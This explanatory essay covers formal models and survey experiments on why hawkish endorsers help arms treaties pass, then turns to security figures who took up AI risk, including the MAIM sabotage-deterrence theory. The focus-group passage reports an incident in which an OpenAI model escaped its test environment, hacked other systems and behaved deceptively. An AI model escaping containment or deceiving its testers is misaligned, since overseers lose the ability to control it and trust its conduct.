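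Kenneth Schultz drew on Calvert's work in a 2005 article about rival countries. According to Goldfien, Schultz also noted that a leader of a hawkish party who pursues diplomacy moves toward the political center, which may please voters there. That could make a hawk's peace policy popular even if nobody learned anything from it about the other country.

### The ratification premium

In 2018, Schultz, Kreps and a third colleague applied the argument to the Senate rather than voters. They argued that a dovish president could make up for his disadvantage by making larger side payments than a hawk would need to, which they called a ratification premium. They wrote that Hubert Humphrey could also have gone to China if he had beaten Nixon in 1968, but "his ticket would have been more expensive."

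Their model has three players: a president, a pivotal senator whose vote decides the matter, and an endorser who specializes in defense. Events happen in this order:

1. Chance determines whether the adversary will comply with a treaty or cheat. The president and the endorser find out which, but the pivotal senator does not.
2. The president proposes a treaty and may offer the endorser a side payment, which the pivotal senator can see.
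3. The adversary accepts if the American cuts are large enough.
4. The endorser decides whether to support the treaty.
5. The pivotal senator votes. If the treaty passes, the United States cuts its forces, and the adversary does so only if it is the complying kind.

All three Americans care about what the country can consume and about its share of whatever it is competing for abroad. Each one's satisfaction is

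(1 − mD) + g × mD/(mD + mF)

where mD is the share of its resources that the United States spends on arms and mF is the adversary's share. The first part falls as American military spending rises. The second part rises as the United States gains on its adversary. A hawk is someone with a high g, who gives the competition more weight.

Suppose both countries spend 0.2 and a treaty would cut both to 0.1. If the adversary complies, the balance between them stays the same and everyone gains the 0.1 saved. If it cheats and keeps spending 0.2, the American share of the contest drops from a half to a third. The change for each person is then 0.1 − g/6.

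| | Hawkishness (g) | Change if the adversary complies | Change if it cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.017 |
| Pivotal senator | 1.5 | +0.1 | −0.15 |
| Endorser | 2 | +0.1 | −0.233 |

The dovish president gains a little even from a treaty that the adversary breaks, because he wanted to spend less on arms anyway. The pivotal senator needs to be more than 60% confident of compliance before she votes yes, and his signature cannot add to her confidence, since he would have signed whether or not the adversary was going to comply. A president whose g was above 0.6 would lose from being cheated, so she could infer from his signature alone that the treaty was safe, and he would not need an endorser. But this advantage does not keep growing with hawkishness, because in the full model a sufficiently hawkish president refuses any cuts that the adversary would accept.

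The endorser knows whether the treaty is safe, but he may not belong to the president's party. Suppose he values denying the president a success at 0.12. If the treaty is safe, he gains 0.1 from it and gives up 0.12, so he will endorse it for a side payment of 0.02. If it is unsafe, he loses 0.233 as well as the 0.12, so he needs a side payment of 0.353.

An endorsement can persuade even if the president gave the endorser something in return, because the pivotal senator can see how much he gave. If the endorser settled for something near 0.02, she can infer that the treaty is safe, because the endorser would never have accepted so little for an unsafe one. She would vote against a treaty endorsed for 0.353 or more. The president also has no reason to offer that much, since an unsafe treaty is worth only 0.017 to him.

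These numbers simplify the published model. Kreps and colleagues assume in their proofs that nobody would want more American arms in response to cuts by the adversary. A dove with a g of 0.5 violates that assumption when both countries start at 0.2, but a dove with a g of 0.9 satisfies it if the United States starts at 0.3. That dove still gains slightly from a treaty that the adversary breaks, so the argument is unaffected.

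An endorser may demand something in return for his support even from a president of his own party, because the treaty itself may leave him worse off. Suppose the treaty cut American spending to 0.075 and the adversary's to 0.1. If the adversary complied, the pivotal senator would still gain 0.018, but the more hawkish endorser would lose 0.018 and want at least that much in return.

### What the president can do without paying

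A dovish president who will not offer side payments for a hawk's endorsement can propose cuts small enough for the hawk to support anyway, and the Senate will approve them. Or he can propose deeper cuts without an endorsement, which the pivotal senator would accept if she knew they were safe. She has to reject the deeper cuts some of the time, because if she always approved them, he would propose them even when the adversary was going to cheat.

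Kreps and colleagues explain why a president might bargain with the endorser instead of directly with the pivotal senator. The senator is busy, and she usually gets a treaty closer to her own views if the president must first satisfy a more hawkish colleague. The president may also save money. To convince her by payment alone that the treaty is safe, he would have to offer more than any president with an unsafe treaty would. The endorser already knows whether the treaty is safe and needs no such proof. This saving should be greatest for the most dovish presidents, because they have the most to gain from an unsafe treaty.

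The side payment could in theory be anything, such as a dam or a judgeship. But an endorser who took a dam for calling a treaty safe would look corrupt and undermine his own message. He does better asking for more military effort in an area the treaty doesn't cover, which also makes up for some of the cuts he dislikes. In the version of the model with side payments, the president's best treaty makes the cuts that someone halfway between the president and the endorser in hawkishness would choose. Because the added effort elsewhere offsets some of the published cuts, they exaggerate how far a dovish president reduces the country's military effort.

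### What polarization does to the price

Polarization raises the value of denying the president a success. In the example, if the endorser's partisan benefit from doing so rises from 0.12 to 0.2, what he demands in return for endorsing a safe treaty rises from 0.02 to 0.1, which is everything the president stands to gain. If the endorser demands more than that, the president is better off refusing.

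The amount the endorser demands for backing an unsafe treaty rises equally, so the difference between the two amounts stays at 0.333. His endorsement would be as informative as before if the president could meet his demand.

The pivotal senator may also have a partisan motive. If defeating the president is worth 0.05 to her, she needs to be 80% confident that the adversary will comply, instead of 60%. If it is worth more than 0.1, she will vote no even if she is certain of compliance. An endorsement from a general or former secretary of state cannot change her vote then, because more information about the treaty would make no difference to her. This may be true of some of the Republicans who voted against New START despite its endorsers, although the model cannot show how many.

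Kreps and colleagues also expect more presidents to face a dove's credibility problem, because polarization widens the distance between a Democratic president and the pivotal senator. They expect treaties to contain smaller cuts and presidents to have more reason to use executive agreements, which do not need approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

### Hawks in democracies, doves in autocracies

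All these models assume that a leader needs somebody's approval. Goldfien asked what happens when one of the leaders, like Gorbachev, does not face voters. Gorbachev was a dove and acted like one, yet he did as much as Reagan to end the Cold War.

Goldfien argues that making peace with a rival requires a leader to want it and to be able to get it accepted at home. Doves are more likely to want peace, while hawks are better able to win support for it, and elections determine which advantage matters more. In a democracy, a hawk's credibility with voters is valuable, and foreign governments like dealing with hawks because their agreements are more likely to last. Mao Zedong told Nixon he would rather deal with rightists because they could carry out what leftists only discussed. In an autocracy, the public has little say, so a dove can act on his preferences, and his eagerness for peace makes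 him an attractive partner.

An autocrat may still answer to generals or party officials. Goldfien thinks a hawk has no special advantage with them, because they usually know as much about foreign affairs as the hawk does. A hawk's support is informative only to people who know less. By the same reasoning, a hawk's endorsement should sway a senator who knows little about missiles more than it sways a specialist.

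Goldfien examined the peace between Egypt and Israel as well as the end of the Cold War. When Menachem Begin became Israel's prime minister in 1977, Time called him a "superhawk." Because even he accepted a withdrawal from Sinai, much of the Israeli public concluded that there was no alternative. Shortly before the Israeli parliament voted on the Camp David accords in 1978, 75% of Israelis supported them. According to Henry Kissinger, Egyptian president Anwar Sadat believed that only a strong Israeli leader could make peace. Sadat kept pursuing peace after several of his foreign ministers resigned in protest, and his police broke up student demonstrations against his trip to Jerusalem.

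The two cases differ in many ways. Egypt and Israel were neighbors fighting over territory, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and had no major territorial dispute, so geography or land is less likely to explain both outcomes. But because both cases are successes that paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, they show only that this combination can produce peace, not that it works more often than others. Goldfien suggests looking at the full set of rivalries.

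Goldfien's classification of Sadat as a dove is also debatable. It is based on what Sadat told American diplomats before and soon after he took power. Cukierman and Tommasi count him as a hawk because he led a fairly effective war against Israel in 1973. If they are right, a hawk made peace in an autocracy, where Goldfien expects hawks to be at a disadvantage.

The two autocrats were also less free than the theory implies. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, and hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev ten years later. Both groups had grievances besides foreign policy, but a leader who ignores elections can still be attacked for his concessions. Cukierman and Tommasi allowed for this, noting that in many countries, especially developing ones, a policy can succeed only if key interest groups approve of it, and that these groups can act on their disapproval in ways "ranging from binding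 referenda to assassinations."

Evidence from economic policy gives Goldfien some support. Cukierman and Tommasi cite a comparison of thirteen countries that adopted market reforms. Only three had right-wing governments, and two of those were the military dictatorships in Chile and South Korea. Like Goldfien's autocratic doves, their rulers could follow their own preferences without first convincing voters.

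### How well the assumptions hold

The models treat each decision as a separate event, so they do not directly cover a hawk who supports one agreement after another. In the example, the endorsement is persuasive because cheating would leave the endorser 0.233 worse off. If his colleagues came to believe that his g had fallen below 0.6, they would expect him to like unsafe treaties too, and they would learn nothing from his support.

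Richard Lugar's career fits this reasoning. By 2010 he had fought for so many treaties that few colleagues could have been surprised by his support for New START, and Obama's officials concentrated on Jon Kyl. But his record also made his opposition to the test ban in 1999 more damaging. By Calvert's logic, a senator who usually supports treaties sends his strongest signal when he rejects one. A hawk who wants both his support and his opposition to carry weight probably has to reject some agreements, as Henry Jackson did with SALT II. Demanding new weapons with each agreement may also help, since it reminds colleagues that he still cares about military strength.

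Kreps and colleagues have a better explanation of why doves keep their reputation. Voters hear about the treaty but know little about the military spending the president approved to get it. A Democratic president can therefore appear dovish while spending more on defense than a less dovish president would have.

A more serious problem is that the model has only one endorser, who knows the truth. If that were accurate, a single hawk's endorsement would settle the question even if the hawk risked little by giving it and many others refused, because their refusals might be partisan. Senators did not behave that way in 1999, when former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs spoke on both sides of the test ban. Some Republicans may have cared more about defeating Clinton than about the treaty. The experts also likely disagreed sincerely or were unsure, as General Shalikashvili was about the physics, in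 which case senators could not learn the truth from any one endorsement.

The model also assumes that the pivotal senator sees the side payment, and that the president makes it only if the treaty passes. The payments for SALT II and New START were public, but Ashton Carter promised to keep quiet about the trades that senators made before the Nunn-Lugar vote. Secrecy would be most dangerous if the president wanted a treaty for its own sake. If the dovish president in the example valued passage itself at more than 0.336, he would gain by paying the endorser's full price for an unsafe treaty, and a senator who could not see the payment might be fooled.

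Presidents have sometimes made concessions without getting the endorsements they sought in return, as Jimmy Carter did on SALT II and Obama did with Kyl on New START. Kreps and colleagues used these two treaties to illustrate how a dove bargains, but neither president traded concessions for an endorsement as neatly as in the model.

The adversary is also more passive in the model than in real negotiations. A dovish president might use the Senate's hawks as an excuse to demand more from Moscow, and so win their endorsement without side payments at home. Kreps and colleagues answer that an endorser could still ask for more after the signing. Moscow might also refuse a treaty if it expected the side payments to wipe out the treaty's benefits, though it does not seem to have objected to the ones Carter and Obama made.

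They are cautious about applying the argument outside arms control. Legislators also rely on better-informed colleagues on other technical subjects, such as climate change and trade. But few interest groups lobby on missile limits, whereas many lobby on trade. More lobbying means more people who want side payments. It also gives legislators other sources of information, so the gap between what they know and what the president knows is smaller.

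## What experiments show about hawkish and military messengers

If only Nixon could go to China, then a hawk should lose less support at home than a dove for making the same peace offer. History is a poor test of this because a dove who expects trouble at home may make an offer only when he is fairly sure that the adversary will welcome it, so doves' past offers may have been unusually safe. Researchers have therefore invented leaders, described them as hawks to some survey respondents and as doves to others, and compared the answers.

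### The same offer from a hawk and a dove

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) reported a series of such experiments, one of which Mattes and Weeks (2018) described in an article for general readers. In that experiment, conducted in April and May 2017, they asked a representative sample of 1,200 Americans to imagine a President Richards in 2027, facing a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. Some respondents read that he was known as a hawk and others that he was known as a dove, and the researchers also varied his party. Half then learned that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and canceled exercises there, and half that he had left policy unchanged.

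The gesture was unpopular whether a hawk or a dove made it. Compared with leaving policy unchanged, it raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the United States, they penalized both presidents, but the dove more. If China responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk and still penalized the dove.

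Mattes and Weeks found support for two explanations. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, as Cukierman and Tommasi's theory predicts. They were also more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate, which Schultz had suggested might please voters in the center. Looking moderate does little for a retired general, who doesn't need votes as a president does, but he might still convince people that a treaty is safe.

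Withdrawing troops from the Arctic hurt a hawkish president's approval less than a dove's, but it hurt both. The experiment may overstate how much approval a president would lose by signing an arms treaty, because President Richards withdrew before knowing what China would do, whereas the treaties that Nixon and Reagan signed bound both countries.

Mattes and Weeks wrote their 2018 article as President Trump prepared to meet the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. They thought a failed summit would hurt Trump less than it would have hurt Barack Obama. Kreps and colleagues argued in a companion article that Trump could not count on a hawk's advantage.

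### How a foreign hawk's offer looks

Peace also requires the adversary to respond. In a study published in 2022, Mattes and Weeks told Americans that a fictional Russian leader, known for favoring either military or diplomatic solutions, had closed some of Russia's Arctic bases, and asked whether the United States should close some of its own. The United States was the weaker Arctic power in the version they ran in April 2021, with 2,389 people, and the stronger in the version they ran that May, with 2,186.

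| US position in the Arctic | Russian gesture | Respondents who would close US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Closes 1 of 7 bases | 37% | 16 points |
| Stronger | Closes 5 of 7 bases | 45% | 12 points |
| Weaker | Closes 1 of 9 bases | 18% | under 3 points* |
| Weaker | Closes 7 of 9 bases | 44% | 6 points |

*\* Not statistically significant.*

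When the Russian leader closed a single base, respondents were 31 points more likely to believe that he wanted peace if he was a dove than if he was a hawk. They suspected that a hawk's friendliness was a trick. Mattes and Weeks had expected a larger sacrifice to remove much of this suspicion, but it made no significant difference. The leader's reputation mattered least when Russia would have stayed stronger after its gesture, because few respondents wanted to close American bases in that case, whether he was a hawk or a dove.

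A hawk may therefore lose abroad some of what he gains at home. We can't calculate the net effect, because one experiment measured disapproval of a president and the other measured support for closing bases. Both also surveyed only Americans. Still, Mao told Nixon that he liked rightists, and a foreign government worried about Senate ratification could reasonably prefer a hawk even if it doubts his motives. Inspections also make his motives less important.

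The problem hardly arises for endorsers in the Senate, because Moscow had already signed a treaty by the time Henry Jackson or Sam Nunn had to decide whether to support it.

### Parties and the word "hawk"

Mattes and Weeks told respondents each leader's reputation, but voters often know only a politician's party. In two national survey experiments published in 2021, Joshua Kertzer, Deborah Jordan Brooks and Stephen Brooks found that Americans' stereotypes of the two parties were generally weaker in foreign policy than in domestic policy. A Republican with no record on defense may therefore get little of a hawk's credibility from the party label.

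The word "hawk" is itself appealing. In its *Hawk-Dove Experiment* (2026), the polling company YouGov asked 1,107 American adults from March 6 to 9 whether the United States should use military force frequently, or rarely or never, to promote its policy. For a random half, the question also called people with the first view hawks and people with the second doves.

| | Frequent force, without label | Frequent force, with "hawk" | Rare force, without label | Rare force, with "dove" |
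|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 14% | 20% | 45% | 38% |
| Republicans | 21% | 44% | 19% | 9% |
| Independents | 15% | 11% | 47% | 37% |
| Democrats | 5% | 6% | 69% | 67% |
| Men | 13% | 25% | 46% | 36% |
| Women | 16% | 15% | 44% | 39% |

Adding the labels doubled the share of Republicans on the hawkish side and halved the share on the dovish side. Among men who described themselves as completely masculine, 35% chose "hawk", but only 14% chose the same position when it had no label. YouGov concluded that surveys using the labels may overstate support for a militaristic foreign policy.

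YouGov asked people about themselves, so its results do not show whom they would trust. But the results suggest that Republicans might like a messenger described as a hawk partly because they like the word. This probably does not explain the advantage Mattes and Weeks found for hawks, because their 2021 experiments, modeled on the earlier one, described leaders by whether they favored military or diplomatic solutions.

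Politicians have a further reason to want a hawk's reputation. In *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, Friedman (2022) used American election surveys to show that hawkish positions helped candidates even after he accounted for whether voters agreed with those positions. Voters saw these candidates as stronger leaders, though not as more decent or compassionate. He then ran an experiment, which confirmed that hawkish positions make a leader look stronger. This suggests that a senator who supports an arms treaty risks looking weaker. Demanding a new submarine or missile in return may protect the senator's image as well as the country's military position.

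### Officers, experts and party leaders

Experiments on military endorsements have mostly concerned wars, not treaties. James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp told survey respondents that senior officers supported or opposed sending American forces abroad. The officers' opposition reduced public support by more than their endorsement increased it. If treaties work the same way, the Joint Chiefs' opposition would hurt a president more than their support would help him. That would help explain why Kennedy and Nixon worked so hard to keep the chiefs from objecting, and why the chiefs' support did so little for the test ban in 1999.

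Climate change is a closer parallel to acting against type, because many Republican politicians have questioned the science. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs showed people corrections of climate misinformation and varied who made them. Corrections from Republicans were the most persuasive, but large differences between the parties remained. Accepting that scientists agree about a problem is also easier than accepting a costly policy to solve it.

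How much a nonpartisan expert can influence opinion depends on the issue. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) compared the effects of messages on a range of international issues. On some issues, even unnamed experts or experts aligned with the other party could change people's minds, but on others only a message from a party had any effect. A retired general would be a useful messenger on the first kind of issue and nearly useless on the second.

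When a messenger's party matters, the party's leader may have the most influence. POLITICO and the polling firm Public First ran a randomized experiment on endorsements of a tax bill, summarized in Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. On some measures, his endorsement had more than twice the effect of one from other Republican lawmakers, and endorsements from Democrats hardly moved his supporters. His opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist him, so his endorsement could drive Democrats away.

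### From survey respondents to senators

Nearly all of these experiments measured the opinions of ordinary people, while arms treaties depended on senators. In their 2022 study, Mattes and Weeks looked separately at respondents who resembled political elites in age, sex, education, income and interest in politics, and found that they reacted much like other respondents. But unlike these respondents, a senator may have known the endorser for years, can ask for something in return for a vote, and must consider the next primary.

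Every respondent also read about President Richards's decision, whereas many Americans had heard nothing about New START. A hawk's endorsement can't change the minds of voters who never hear of it, but it could still protect a senator later if a rival brings up the vote.

Senators and presidents may face different incentives too. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck reported two large survey experiments on how the public judges a president's handling of an international crisis. They concluded that members of Congress gain by acting as people expect of their party, while presidents gain by acting against type. If this also holds for treaties, the hawk's advantage that Mattes and Weeks measured applies mostly to presidents. A Republican senator who endorses a Democratic president's treaty could persuade colleagues and still lose voters, as Richard Lugar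 may have done.

The experiments also leave out endorsers who disagree with each other, as former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs did about the test ban. Respondents could not bargain, as Nunn did over SALT II.

Foreign policy professionals are closer to the people whom hawkish messengers need to persuade. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than fifty of them and surveyed nearly five hundred about China. Opinions varied, but many participants complained of "hawkflation," and about a quarter of those surveyed reported instances of professional pressure. This makes a reputation for toughness harder to interpret. If some people sound hawkish only to protect their careers, their support for an agreement is weaker evidence that it is safe than a true hawk's support. But they may also risk more by supporting it publicly.

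### Who delivers a warning about AI

An early experiment on AI came close to testing a hawkish messenger. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, researchers told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning and gave some of them one of three short news articles:

- A senior National Security Council official urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead of China.
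- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking gave much the same warning and appealed to the good of all people.

Only Musk's article made much difference, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. Musk may have been more convincing than Hawking, or readers may have responded better to a plain warning than to an appeal to common humanity. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the two articles differed in both speaker and message. It also left out the most useful comparison, an article in which the security official warned against a race. The official instead argued for an American buildup, as people would expect.

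None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here gave one group a warning about AI from a hawk and another group the same warning from a dove. In an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, it mattered little whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, but neither is known for views on defense. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 111 security professionals gave their views on AI, but the study did not measure how many other people would believe them.

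The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* compared three well-known speakers in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Pope Leo XIV said AI must be designed for the human good, Missouri Republican senator Josh Hawley called it a threat, and the AI investor Marc Andreessen said it might be among the best things people had ever made. Voters agreed least with Andreessen. Again, each speaker had a different message, and since 71% of voters had a negative view of AI's effect on society, Andreessen's message might have lost whoever delivered it.

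The most recent evidence is from small focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August, in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

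By Calvert's reasoning, the executives should have been good messengers, because people who sell AI have an obvious reason to call it safe. One possible reason they were not is that conservatives suspected them of advertising how powerful their products were. Speaking against apparent interest persuades people only if they cannot think of another motive for it.

For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect." The improvement suggests that a real event can persuade people who are not persuaded by famous names, but the test was not randomized, and the new script made other changes too, such as admitting that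 the danger sounded like science fiction.

### AI as a security threat

A security message about AI seems to appeal to conservatives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans that October. Respondents repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs and children did best, and human extinction did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well overall and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The researchers did not attribute the messages to different speakers, and they measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone changed their mind.

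Security framing can also increase support for building AI weapons. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% of Americans supported developing such weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), based on surveys in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support military AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that warning people about AI increases their support for military AI. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who fear the technology don't want an adversary to be the only one with it.

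*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials already cite security as a reason to avoid restraint. When they treat a lead in AI as a matter of national survival, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation." Voters seem less persuaded by that argument than this suggests. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), based on an April 2026 poll, found that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found majorities for binding oversight in both parties, however it framed the question. Its most popular proposal, a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, had 86% support.

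It is less clear whether a foreign threat makes the parties friendlier to each other. In one experiment, reading about Russia's invasion of Ukraine modestly reduced partisan hostility, but another experiment on foreign threats found no significant reduction on any of four measures.

There is also little evidence that security framing builds American support for international limits on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between sets of rules whose features varied at random. On average they preferred international to national regulation, most clearly for military AI, but the Americans had no clear preference. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a test in which some participants first imagined being president when China made an AI breakthrough. The test had only 42 participants, from an online group of people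 interested in AI, and asked them how likely cooperation was, not whether they wanted it.

In the Engagious groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips and using them against the United States. Some of the conservative men feared that if the United States regulated its own companies, nothing would bind China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

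## Former officials and strategists who took up AI risk

### The National Security Commission on AI, 2021

In 2021, the most prominent official study of AI and American security concluded that the country needed more AI, and quickly. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018, produced the study. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Work expected great powers to use AI tools as "weapons of first resort," according to The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*. The fifteen commissioners also included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, companies that could expect to sell the government much of what the commission recommended.

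NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commission wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI warfare by 2025. It also wanted the government to double spending on non-military AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chips at least two generations ahead of China's.

The commission also asked for some restraint. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the same NSCAI report, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but urged Washington to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to declare the same. Nobody could verify such promises, but the commission thought they might help because a government that trusted its rivals not to automate nuclear launches would have less reason to automate its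 own. It also proposed talks with both countries about AI and crises, and research on how to verify future limits on AI weapons.

All of these limits concerned weapons. The commission did not ask anyone to slow the development of AI itself.

### Kissinger and Allison, 2023

Henry Kissinger, who had persuaded conservative senators to support SALT I, spent part of his last years on AI. In October 2023, less than seven weeks before he died at 100, he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who had served in the Pentagon under President Clinton.

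In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) argued from nuclear history that even bitter enemies share some interests. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries and terrorists, and they agreed on some limits even while each tried to get ahead. Kissinger and Allison wrote that only the United States and China could now train the most advanced AI models, so the two countries had a short time to agree on rules.

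Kissinger and Allison wanted a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. It would propose mandatory safeguards, such as testing new models for extreme risks before companies released them. They also wanted President Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI arms control privately that November. They hoped formal negotiations would eventually produce an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

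They rejected more drastic proposals, including Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause. They wrote that no great power had ever given up a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

That claim makes their proposal harder to carry out, as do the differences they described between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, and it moves too fast for long negotiations. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) described two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, whereas governments ran the nuclear race. AI is also hard to count or observe. *The Path to AI Arms Control* attributes past limits to each side's ability to check what the other was doing, but it does not explain how anyone would check limits on AI. A year later, Allison (2024) still recommended nuclear history as a guide, though he granted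 that nobody had confident answers about AI's risks.

Biden and Xi did discuss AI that November. A year later, they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as NSCAI had proposed.

### Deterrence by sabotage, March 2025

Schmidt returned to the subject in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepared data for training AI models and had military contracts. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The three men advised the United States not to rush to build it through a program like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. They still wanted the country to compete with China, partly by making more of its own chips.

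The best-known part of the paper is a theory of deterrence that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The argument runs as follows:

1. The first country to control a superintelligence could dominate all the others.
2. If that country lost control of it, the others would be in danger too.
3. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whether it is likely to succeed or fail.
4. The rival also has the means, from secretly corrupting the software during training to destroying data centers.
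5. Since each government expects this, none tries to build superintelligence alone.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger that an AI race will lead to war. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which would be hard to miss, but under MAIM a government has to act before its rival finishes building its AI system, based on an estimate of how close the rival is.

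Such estimates may be poor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that AI projects would need enough security to keep their technology from terrorists and criminals, but not so much that rival governments could no longer watch and sabotage the work. It is not clear that any level of security would do both.

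Leaders would also have to accept the theory before it could restrain them, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out. A government that thought superintelligence was far off or harmless would not expect anyone to attack its data centers, and might see such an attack as the start of an ordinary war.

The risk of war is probably the most serious objection. Destroying a data center would be a dramatic step for the United States or China, and most past sabotage of this kind took place in wartime. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the country seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. This might justify a strike, but it would not make the target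 less likely to hit back. A better reply is that an unrestrained race could also lead to war, as *Against racing to AGI* accepts.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the paper's four main points, the first of which is that superintelligence leads to world domination. Much of the paper's argument depends on this claim, because a government would hardly risk a war over a smaller advantage. Evidence from RAND suggests that the belief is dangerous whether or not it is true. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing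 the government's normal procedures.

Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), would rather deter conflict by making the systems that AI depends on more resilient, so that attacking them is less tempting. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposes to do this without slowing American progress.

MAIM does not require a treaty, so its supporters have nothing to bring to the Senate. It also does not require China's consent, which may appeal to people who distrust Beijing but leaves the United States and China each guessing what the other would tolerate.

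### Mark Beall and the two races, June 2025

Mark Beall directed AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. By June 2025, when he testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, he worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial, military and political advantage, and he wanted the United States to win it. He called for better protection of American technology, less regulation, and much faster adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The second was a race toward superintelligence, and he thought no country could win it. He compared it to the Cuban missile crisis, when the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war. He said the United States might need a treaty and should be open to narrow talks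 with Beijing. He thought a deal might be possible if the two governments could verify it.

Beall's proposal is close to what Nixon offered conservatives in 1972, when he limited some missiles and promised to build every weapon the agreements did not cover. Beall included concessions to hawks from the start, so a member of Congress could support talks without appearing soft on China.

But Nixon's two promises were easier to keep separate. A new submarine did not bring the country closer to the missile defenses that the ABM Treaty banned. Commercial AI uses the same chips and researchers, and often the same models, as superintelligence would, so winning Beall's first race could speed up the second. Inspectors would have to tell permitted projects from banned ones, probably in the same data centers.

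### The statement against superintelligence, October 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the statement's signers covered a wide ideological range.

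The early signers included Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Neither NSCAI nor Kissinger and Allison had asked for anything as strong as a ban.

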